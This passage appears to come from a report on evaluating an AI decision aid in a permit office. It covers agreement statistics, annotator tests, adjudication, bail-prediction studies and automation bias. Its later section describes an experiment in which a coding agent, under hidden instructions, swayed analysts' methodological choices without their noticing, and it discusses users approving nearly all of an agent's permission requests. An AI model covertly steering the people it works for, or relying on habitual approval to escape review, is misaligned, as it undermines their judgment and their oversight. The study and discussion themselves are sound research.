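An aid can also agree with officers better than they agree with one another, though this is less impressive than it sounds. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ETS, an American testing organisation, in which pupils learning English described a picture in writing. Two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. The automated score had a correlation of 0.99 with the "true score", the average an answer would get from a great many raters.

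The true score can't be observed, so ETS estimates that correlation by dividing the correlation between machine and human by the square root of the correlation between two humans. The machine's correlation with a single rater must therefore have been about 0.99 × √0.82, or 0.90. That's higher than the 0.82 between two humans because each human score contains some noise from that rater's slips and moods. This noise affects both scores when two humans are compared, but only the human's score when the machine is compared with a human, if the machine is consistent.

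The baseline needn't be expensive. In the ETS data, 568 of the 11,532 test takers, about one in 20, had two human scores.

### The standards for scoring essays

Testing organisations have long experience of deciding when a machine can do a human reader's job. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out the guidelines that many of them adopted. Casabianca and colleagues list the thresholds that came into wide use:

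- The quadratic weighted kappa, or the correlation, between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70. A correlation of 0.70 squared is 0.49, so the machine's scores then account for about half of the variation in human scores.
- Agreement between machine and human should fall less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans.
- The average machine score should differ from the average human score by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

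The first two criteria apply together. If human readers agree at 0.95, the machine must score above 0.85. If they agree at only 0.65, it still needs 0.70, so poor human marking can't bring the machine's requirement below that level.

Williamson and colleagues wrote the guidelines for automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests. A machine that meets them can replace one of the two people who used to read every essay, because the two scores are still nearly as consistent as before. The remaining reader can catch an absurd score. A permit office that wants the aid to act alone would be giving it more autonomy than this, because no person would review each case.

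Besides agreement, Williamson and colleagues wanted evidence that the machine's capabilities suited the purpose of the test, that its scores related sensibly to independent measures, that the scores held up across tasks and test forms, and that the consequences for different groups were acceptable.

Aid B would fail the first two thresholds, with a kappa of 0.59 and a gap of 0.20 from the officers' baseline. It would pass the third because the officers refuse 5% of files and the aid 8%, a difference of only 0.14 standard deviations, given a standard deviation of 0.22 in the officers' decisions. That difference still means 80 refusals a month instead of 50. The permit office can use the structure of these rules, but it should set its own thresholds.

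The thresholds were still in wide use when Casabianca and colleagues wrote in 2023, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's school tests, used exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its measures. ETS researchers have proposed an additional one, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score / variance of the true scores)

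A PRMSE of 0 means the machine predicts true scores no better than giving everyone the average would, and 1 means it predicts them perfectly. Unlike kappa, PRMSE isn't limited by noise in the human ratings. Casabianca and colleagues mention one test question with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. The machine would normally have been acceptable on the older measures, even though it predicted true scores poorly. Nobody has yet settled on a pass mark for PRMSE, which is why they did the study.

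### Can the aid stand in for a member of the group?

The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues does away with a fixed kappa threshold. It asks whether the aid represents a group of people as well as one of its own members does. In the permit office it would work like this:

1. At least three officers independently decide the same random sample of files. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 are usually enough.
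2. The analyst sets one officer aside. For each file, she works out what share of the remaining officers gave the same answer as the absent officer, and what share gave the same answer as the aid.
3. Whichever of the two has the higher share wins the file. A tie counts as a win for both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the aid's share of wins is significantly higher than the officer's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the aid is.
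5. The analyst repeats this for each officer and corrects for having run several tests. The aid passes if it beats at least half of the officers on this basis.

Suppose the aid and the absent officer tie on 88 of 100 files, the aid is closer to the others on 5, and the officer is closer on 7. Counting ties as wins for both, the aid wins 93% and the officer 95%. With an allowance of 15 percentage points, the aid meets the requirement because its share is clearly above 80%.

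Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 20 points when the humans are experts, 15 when they are skilled annotators and 10 when they are crowd workers. They argue that experts cost more and are more reliable. But this makes the test most forgiving where the human standard is highest. With a 20-point allowance, the aid could pass even if the officer was closer on 12 files and the aid on only two. A pass means the aid is good enough given the savings, so for binding refusals the office may want a much smaller allowance.

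The test assumes that nobody has the correct answers and that the group's judgment is a fair substitute. If the officers are careless, an aid can pass by being less careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask users to report how well the humans agreed.

A more immediate problem is that an aid can pass without reading a file when refusals are rare. In a sample with five refusals and 95 approvals, aid A ties with a careful officer on all 95 approvals. Ties count as wins, so its share of wins is 95% against her 100%, which is enough to pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In one of their tasks, rating whether summaries were consistent with the original article, 89% of the human scores were 5 out of 5, and a model that always answered 5 would have passed.

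They correct for this by weighting each file by the inverse of how common its majority answer is. Each refusal then counts 100 / 5 = 20 times and each approval 100 / 95 = 1.05 times, so refusals and approvals carry equal weight overall. Aid A's share of wins drops to 50%, and it fails. The weighted result is less precise, because five files now carry half the weight. By their formula for the effective sample size, the 100 files are equivalent to only about 19 equally weighted ones. The office would do better to include more refusals in the sample from the start.

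The original results, from 2024-era models such as GPT-4o, were mixed. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method. With plain instructions, no model passed when judging conversations with chatbots or rating summaries overall.

Omar and colleagues, including all three people who devised the original test, have since published a version that suits offices better. The original requires the same people to answer every file, but officers usually divide files between them. The new test requires at least three human answers per file, which can come from different people on different files. It replaces one human answer per file with the aid's and measures how much agreement changes, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle several raters. It repeats this on many random resamples of the files. The aid passes if disagreement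 rises by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the resamples.

Suppose three officers agree with one another at 0.79, so their disagreement is 0.21. When an aid replaces one of them, disagreement is allowed to rise to 0.23, so agreement must stay above 0.77. If the aids disagree with each officer as often as in the tables above, agreement would fall to 0.65 with aid B and 0.38 with aid A. Both would fail, and aid A can no longer pass just because many cases are easy approvals.

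Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing at rating persuasion or hate speech. A supplier's claim that its model has replaced human reviewers elsewhere is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on permits.

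The best evidence that the test works comes from a dataset of small photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items are often enough for the test, but simulations showed that tasks with only two possible answers need more, which is the main limitation for the permit office.

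An aid can also pass when tested against a whole group but fail against part of it. Four models passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, but only one still passed when the researchers tested them separately against each of 13 demographic groups of annotators. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. If the permit office has a strict team and a lenient team, it should check the aid against each.

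### Sending disagreements to a third person

All these measures compare the aid with people, so neither test can detect mistakes they share. The office can find some of these mistakes by asking a third person to decide selected files from scratch.

Suppose the analyst sends the adjudicator the 50 files on which aid B and the officers disagreed, and the adjudicator sides with the officers on 30 and with the aid on 20. Crediting the aid with those 20 raises its score from 95% to 97%. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this method discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives special attention to its problems.

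The main problem is that the aid's score can only go up. The adjudicator never sees the 950 files on which the aid and the officer agreed, so she can't mark any of those answers wrong. If she tossed a coin for each of the 50 disagreements, she would side with the aid about 25 times and its score would rise to about 97.5%.

The officer and the aid can also be wrong when they agree. Suppose a café has moved two doors along the street and its insurance certificate still gives the old address. The officer and the aid both check the date but miss the address, so they approve and the log records their agreement as a success.

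*Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard*, a paper on the statistics of medical tests, discusses Meier's 1998 proposal to send the adjudicator a random sample of agreements along with the disagreements. The permit office could send her all 50 disagreements, all 40 shared refusals (since they are few and the stakes are high) and a random 91 of the 910 shared approvals. At 12 minutes each, she would need about 36 hours to review these 181 files.

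Suppose the adjudicator finds that two of the 91 shared approvals she read were wrong, and one of the 40 shared refusals. She read a tenth of the shared approvals, so the two errors represent about 20. The aid's estimated errors are the 30 disagreements in which it was wrong, plus 20, plus one, or 51 in 1,000. Its accuracy is therefore about 95%, two points lower than the estimate from resolving the disagreements alone. The officers were wrong in 20 disagreements and made the same 21 shared errors, so they were right about 96% of the time. These estimates are rough, because finding two errors in 91 files is consistent with anywhere from about two to 70 errors in the full 910. If that range is too wide for the decision, the adjudicator needs to read more shared approvals.

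The reviewer should work from the same copy of the file the aid received, without knowing what the aid or the staff member decided. Mixing in files on which the two agreed also helps, since otherwise she would know that somebody had made a mistake on every file and might read more suspiciously than usual. Once she has recorded her own decision, she can look at both sets of reasons and note why the aid and the staff member differed.

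Those notes are useful because different disagreements need different remedies. If the aid swapped the day and the month, its developers should fix the error. If the officer rang the insurer and learned something that wasn't in the file, the aid may have read the file correctly and still reached the wrong decision. The office could then let it request missing information or make it escalate such cases. If the rule is unclear, for example about whether a certificate with the old address is valid, neither answer should count as an error until the head of licensing decides what the rule means.

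## When the staff decision is the wrong yardstick

Scoring an aid against staff decisions treats all of those decisions as correct. Most of them are in the permit office, but the adjudicator's sample suggested that officers get about 41 renewals in 1,000 wrong. An aid that copied the officers exactly, mistakes included, would score 100%, while an aid that decided every renewal correctly would disagree with them on those 41 and score about 95.9%. If the office chose between the two on agreement alone, it would pick the less accurate one.

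The same arithmetic shows that agreement is only loosely tied to accuracy. Aid B disagreed with the officers on 50 files, and because there are only two possible verdicts, one side must be wrong each time. If all 41 of the officers' mistakes are among those 50 files, the aid made only nine mistakes. If none of them are, the aid repeated all 41 and added 50 of its own, for a total of 91. An aid with a 95% agreement rate could therefore make less than a quarter as many mistakes as the officers or more than twice as many.

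Agreement with officers becomes a worse measure of the aid's quality as the aid improves, because more of the remaining disagreements come from the officers' mistakes. A developer who adjusts the aid to match those mistakes raises its agreement score but makes its decisions worse.

Biases are a bigger problem than random slips, because they form a pattern that an aid can learn. Suppose officers refuse foreign insurance certificates more readily than domestic ones with the same cover. An aid trained on their past decisions will probably pick up the habit, and scoring it on their current decisions will reward it for that. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, which models this problem and tests it in hiring, finds that inconsistency in biased human decisions can help an algorithm reduce the bias. If an officer sometimes approves a foreign certificate on a whim, the office can see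 that nothing bad happened. The model suggests that removing the bias completely would take extreme conditions.

### Other reference standards

The office could instead ask a panel of experts for the correct answer, wait to see what happens, or measure the relevant fact independently. For the café owner's renewal, it could have three senior officers decide her case with plenty of time and the chance to make phone calls, see whether her tables cause trouble over the summer, or ask the insurer when her cover ends.

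The insurer's record is the best of these because it exists whether or not the office renews the permit, and it doesn't depend on how anyone reads 03/11. But it only covers insurance.

A panel improves on an ordinary officer only if it has more information or more time. If three senior officers look at the same certificate for the same few minutes, two of them may misread the date as 11 March and outvote the one who read it correctly.

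### The eye-screening trial

In the trial behind the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised, in 2018, the experts had much better information than the system. The system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how staff at ten primary care practices, with four hours' training, photographed the eyes of 900 patients and ran the system. Certified photographers then took stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of each retina, and scanned its thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these pictures by majority vote, without seeing the system's answers.

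Both the system and the centre produced a usable result for 819 patients. The centre found more than mild disease in 198 of them, and the system flagged 173 of those. Its sensitivity (the share of patients with more than mild disease that it flagged) was 87.2% after a planned statistical adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.8% to 91.2%. Its specificity (the share of the other patients that it cleared) was 90.7%, with an interval of 88.3% to 92.7%.

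The team had discussed targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity with the regulator beforehand, and both results exceeded them. But the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial gives strong evidence that the system's sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%. An office that sets its own threshold should say whether the aid's estimated score or the whole interval must exceed it.

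Ordinary clinical opinion would have been a poor standard here. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% when measured against the same grading scale. If the trial had used as its standard an ophthalmologist who found a third of the 198 diseased patients, or 66, at least 107 of the system's 173 correct detections would have counted as false alarms.

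The score also depends on what the experts can see. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study whose experts graded the same images as the system, so they couldn't mark it down for disease that the images didn't show. Abràmoff and colleagues give this as one reason for the lower figure in their trial, along with the better photography behind the reference standard and a less selective choice of patients. Even the Wisconsin readers, working from photographs, identified only six of the 19 patients whose thickness scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

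The reading centre produced no complete grading for 40 patients. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed the system was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still enough to pass the test. IDx, the system's maker, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the system beforehand and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

Other makers have since used reading centres. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer system with a centre's expert reviews in more than 1,200 patients, though most of its authors work for the system's maker. IDx-DR is in more than 1,000 clinics, according to a figure from its manufacturer in the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

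### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some later outcomes, such as surgery in the Toronto kidney trial, are themselves staff decisions, so measuring against them still relies on opinion. In criminal justice, researchers often use a new arrest as the outcome, and that depends partly on where the police are looking.

A bigger difficulty is that the original decision can determine whether anyone sees the outcome. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes free until trial. If she releases him, the court can find out whether he is arrested again, but if she jails him, nobody learns what he would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

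It would be a mistake to score an algorithm on released defendants alone and assume that jailed ones with similar records would have behaved the same way. The judge may have jailed a man with a clean record because he threatened a witness in court. The algorithm's data include only the clean record, so it recommends release, and the analyst counts that as a good decision.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) dealt with part of the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Courts had assigned cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

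Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 commit a crime, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and picks the ten riskiest to jail. Because all 90 went free, the researchers can count the crimes among the other 80. If ten of those 80 committed a crime, compared with 14 of the 80 the strict judge released, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at choosing the additional ten to jail.

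This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, but it depends on the two judges having had similar cases. It also counts the lenient judge's own ten detentions toward the algorithm's results, so if she is unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, some of the algorithm's apparent success is due to her judgment. The comparison only works for algorithms that jail more people than she did.

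The best-known results come from a policy simulation in which Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Cutting jailing that much means releasing many people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. The gains would be smaller if judges were responding to real dangers that the records don't contain.

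The result also depends on the analyst measuring what the judge should care about. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequity. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and report that these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. These findings address those two concerns, but not every other concern a judge might have.

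Some judges may be better than others. In the working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look worse just for releasing more people. Overrides raised misconduct before trial by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm didn't have. The decisions of that 10% might make a reasonable yardstick, but an average over all the judges would hide them.

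### A randomised experiment in Dane County

Another way to deal with missing outcomes is to randomise who sees the aid's recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for comparing three systems: a human alone, a human who sees the aid's recommendation, and the aid alone. The paper applies it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must post cash bail or can leave on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

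The aid was the Public Safety Assessment, which scores people on their age and nine facts about their criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. A computer calculated it for every case, but the judge saw it only in a random half. Slides for a talk on the study by one of its authors, Imai (2025), give the counts for 1,891 first arrests:

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
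|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, then new criminal activity | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new criminal activity | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, so conduct on a signature bond is unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. She can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, which the second row counts. She can also demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The last row includes those people but doesn't distinguish them from the others.

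It's still possible to work out how the number of hidden mistakes changed. Because the assignment was random, about the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Some of these people got one, and the rest had to post cash bail. The share who got one and behaved was 0.7 percentage points higher when the judge saw the recommendation, so the share who had to post cash bail unnecessarily must have been 0.7 points lower. With w as the harm of unnecessary cash bail relative to a release followed by a crime, the calculation is:

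change in harm = change in (released, then crime) − w × change in (released, no crime)

(The journal article appears to drop a minus sign in the derivation of this step, but the slides have it, and the article's final formula is correct.)

If the two mistakes count equally, the judge's error rate in the raw counts was about 1.7 percentage points lower when the judge saw the recommendation. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a drop of about nine points to a rise of more than five. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement after adjusting for the features of each case. They describe the results as interim, based on about 40% of the trial's cases, and meant to illustrate the method.

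The method requires the recommendation to affect the arrested person only through the judge's decision. If the judge tells him he has a high risk score and this changes his behaviour, the comparison no longer works. The method also requires that seeing the recommendation in one case doesn't change how the judge decides the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

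#### What can the trial say about the aid alone?

The assessment never decided a case by itself, but its recommendations were recorded. The cases where it agreed with the judge can't show which of them decides better, because both were right or both were wrong. In the cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the two disagreed 284 times. In 195 of these, the assessment recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the court saw how the person behaved after release. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail and the assessment recommended a signature bond.

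Nobody knows how those 89 people would have behaved. The assessment was right about all of them if they would all have stayed out of trouble, and the judge was right about all of them if none would have. The difference between their error rates could therefore fall anywhere in a range 19 percentage points wide. The other half of the trial has only 70 such cases, which narrows the range to about 15 points.

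These bounds were narrow enough to show that the assessment on its own would have demanded unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge. The difference in releases followed by a crime was generally not significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge alone was preferable if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. At lower ratios, the data couldn't show which was better. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the data didn't favour the assessment at any of them.

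This result seems to contradict the other bail studies, but they compared judges and algorithms differently. In cases where the judge didn't see the assessment, it recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge required it 25% of the time. Some of the unnecessary bail it recommended may therefore come from the formula's threshold, and the assessment may still be good at ranking people by risk. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by holding the release rate fixed, and Kleinberg and colleagues' main figures hold either the jailing rate or the crime rate constant. The studies also cover different courts and algorithms. An office whose aid refuses too many people should check whether the cause is the threshold or poor ranking, because the threshold is much easier to change.

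The researchers also gave the assessment's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and its recommendations would also have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. This result is weak evidence about newer models, but researchers could test a newer model on the same 1,891 cases with little extra work, since the method needs only the model's recommendations.

The permit office can calculate similar bounds from its shadow log. Officers approved 40 applications that aid B refused, so inspectors can visit those businesses. Suppose 12 are breaking the rules. The aid was right about those 12 and the officers were right about the other 28, so the aid made 16 more mistakes than the officers on these applications. Officers refused another ten applications that the aid approved, and inspectors can't check those because the businesses have no tables to inspect. Even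 if the aid was right about all ten, it made six more mistakes than the officers per 1,000 renewals. If it was wrong about all ten, it made 26 more.

For refusals over insurance, the office can close the gap completely by asking the insurer about those applicants too. To find out whether officers do better when they see the aid's answers, the office would have to show them the answers in a random half of cases.

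### Decisions with no outcome to check

Some decisions seem to have no correct answer that later events could reveal. Suppose an officer refuses a café's tables because they would leave too little room on a busy pavement. How much room is enough depends on how the council weighs a lively street against the convenience of people in wheelchairs. A summer without complaints wouldn't prove the officer wrong.

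There is a good objection to scoring everything by outcomes. *Judging facts, judging norms*, a paper on training models to judge people, questions the assumption that a system that predicts facts is suited to supporting human judgment. One of its examples is courts that use predictions of reoffending to decide bail. Even if a court knew that a defendant had exactly a 20% chance of reoffending, it would still have to decide whether 20% is high enough to jail him.

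But these decisions usually involve facts as well, such as how much pavement the tables leave clear. If the aid estimates 1.8 metres and a tape measure shows 1.3, the aid is wrong, however much the council values lively streets. The office should score such estimates against independent measurements and keep the judgment separate. If the council has a written rule, such as a minimum of 1.5 metres, the office can also check whether the aid applied it.

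For the judgment that remains, the office can measure consistency. In a paper on American criminal justice, the economist Mullainathan describes how judges differ widely in their treatment of the same type of defendant, and how the same judge varies from day to day. The permit office can check an officer's consistency by giving her a file she decided two months earlier, with the name changed. It can test the aid much more thoroughly by submitting hundreds of files twice, changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as the owner's surname or the order of the documents. Any change in the answer is a fault, even if nobody can say which answer was right.

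An office can also measure the influence of irrelevant factors in its existing records. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* uses about half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, and proposes checking how well an analyst can predict a decision before the judge has heard the case. If the officer's name and the day of the week predict refusals about as well as the contents of the file, the office shouldn't use those refusals to score anything.

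Consistency alone isn't enough, since aid A approves every application and is perfectly consistent. The office also needs people to assess the judgments. It could show pairs of decisions, with their reasons, to a panel that isn't told which came from the aid, and ask which decision applied the council's policy better. The panel should include people outside the licensing team, perhaps a wheelchair user and a café owner, because officers may share assumptions they no longer notice. Successful appeals are useful too, though like complaints they mostly reveal wrongful refusals.

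Sometimes the panel will split because its members want different policies. As with an unclear rule, those cases can't count for or against the aid until the council decides which policy it wants.

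## How staff come to defer to the aid

So far the officers have decided every renewal without seeing the aid's answer. Under prior approval, they see it before they decide. The officer opens the café owner's file and finds "refuse, insurance ends 11 March" above the documents. She now has to decide whether anything is wrong with that answer. She then reads 03/11 on the certificate as 11 March because the aid has just suggested that reading.

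She has looked at the evidence but hasn't made the call to the insurer that would have exposed the mistake. Deference means accepting an answer without the checks that would reveal an error, and it needn't involve laziness or even haste. Her agreement is also weaker evidence that the aid is right, because she may have taken her answer from it.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which she misses something because the aid didn't flag it. The officer who signs the café's refusal makes an error of commission. Suppose the aid lists no problems and proposes approval for a business whose insurance certificate still gives its old address. An officer who would have noticed the address without the aid misses it and approves the renewal, which is an error of omission.

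The classic experiment on both is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Students with nothing at stake flew a simple simulated aircraft and had to respond to events shown on its gauges, which were always right. Some also had a computer, usually right, that alerted them to events and recommended actions. When the computer failed to alert them to an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students who had only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, they followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

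Professionals also defer to decision aids. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
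|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every scan carried a suggestion, so the study can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misjudged without one. The groups did almost equally well with good advice, so an office that tested its staff only on cases the aid got right would conclude that experience hardly mattered. When the advice was bad, the most experienced group did about twice as well as the others, though it was still wrong more often than right.

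Experience may give less protection against omissions. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professional mammography readers worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. One plausible reason is that when the software leaves a faint cancer unmarked, a strong reader may move on from a scan she would otherwise have studied for longer, while a weaker reader would have missed the cancer anyway.

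### Why the checking lapses

Checking takes effort and rarely finds anything. Suppose the aid proposes 950 approvals a month and seven of them are wrong. At nine minutes a file, an officer who checks every one properly works about 20 hours for each mistake she finds. Her attention will probably drift.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) call the extreme case of deference "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. They ran three preregistered experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A typical question has an obvious answer that is wrong and a correct one that takes a moment's thought. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly varied whether it gave the right answer.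 Compared with people working without the assistant, participants did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong.

That pattern is good evidence that people copied answers they could have checked, but the theory built on it is broader. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave hold that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Short puzzles can't establish that for work in which people have training, documents and a reputation to protect.

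Having an answer to hand can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people faced hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. When the researchers supplied AI suggestions, all deliberately wrong, far fewer people took that option. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. A permit officer who doesn't know can call the insurer, but is less likely to do so if the file already seems to contain the answer.

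A heavier workload makes all of this worse. The office budgets 150 hours a month for prior approval, which allows nine minutes a file. If managers see how quickly the aid drafts decisions and send the same officers 2,000 renewals a month, each file gets four and a half minutes. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times, cites an eight-month study at an American technology company where generative AI raised productivity but also brought fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions.

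A good record also encourages deference. An officer can reasonably check less as the aid proves itself if her impression of its record is accurate, but that impression comes from the errors she has noticed. If an aid gets 1% of renewals wrong, there's a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 files in a row contain no errors. And if she signs a wrongful approval, probably nobody complains, so she remembers it as another correct answer. Checking less therefore makes the aid seem more accurate to her, because she notices fewer of its errors.

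Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* suggests that manual review can become habitual, and reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic was arguing for a setting that asks users less often, and the figure is ambiguous. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Similarly, a perfectly attentive officer would accept 99% of the proposals from an aid that is right 99% of the time, so her approval rate alone doesn't show whether she is reading the files.

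Finally, perhaps nobody feels responsible for the check. The officer assumes that the aid has compared the dates, and the people who run the aid assume that she will. The Financial Times column quotes the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls the human in such a system a "moral crumple zone". The officer who signed the letter absorbs the blame for a failure that began elsewhere, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming her may be unfair if she had four minutes and a queue, and it neither gives her more time nor shortens the queue.

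### Analysts who followed a coin toss

The experiments above planted wrong answers. Many decisions, such as how much pavement a café should leave clear, have no single right answer, and an aid can influence them without making a mistake. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in 2026 with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic and the third was in its fellows programme.

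Each analyst evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it. They worked with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, which ran the model Claude Opus 4.8. The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare, or as yield per unit of operating cost
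- compare farms by adjusting their productivity levels for other differences, or by how much each group changed over time
- assess all the cooperative's farms, or only those enrolled in the programme
- weight farms by how much they produce, or count each farm equally

The choices matter because they can change the estimate. A programme that raises harvests by making farmers spend more may look good per hectare but poor per dollar. For each analyst and each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, leave the data unchanged, and change its position if the evidence clearly favoured the other option.

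The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%, because the coin was as likely to land against an analyst's own preference as with it. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% versus 14%). The rate at which they chose the agent's option varied by decision, from 92% for the measure of productivity to 81% for which farms to include, according to OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news report on the study.

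Much of that could be analysts with no view of their own accepting a reasonable suggestion. But among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent argued for the other option, the Romanian news agency Mediafax reports. Only 6% switched when it agreed with them. Some people change their minds anyway, so the 6% serves as a baseline. After statistical adjustment, the agent's opposition accounted for a 53-point increase in switching.

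The influence on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. In the main analysis, this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.069). By this stage the analysts had their own estimates, and the cooperative's board had said it wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. The study also found no clear evidence that the agent led people to recommend something their own estimates contradicted.

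But those estimates resulted from the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The permit office should expect something similar. A written minimum of 1.5 metres of clear pavement limits how far the aid can sway an officer's verdict, but the aid may still sway how she measures that space, for instance whether she counts the area beside a lamp post.

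#### Did the analysts know?

Afterwards the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and just over half felt that they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts who felt they had contributed more had followed the agent about as closely as those who credited the agent.

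Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully capture its influence. The same problem existed before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students asking prices that had been manipulated. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted the influence and the agents mostly denied it. Similarly, an officer who writes "insurance too short" on a refusal may sincerely believe that she worked it out herself, even if the aid influenced her.

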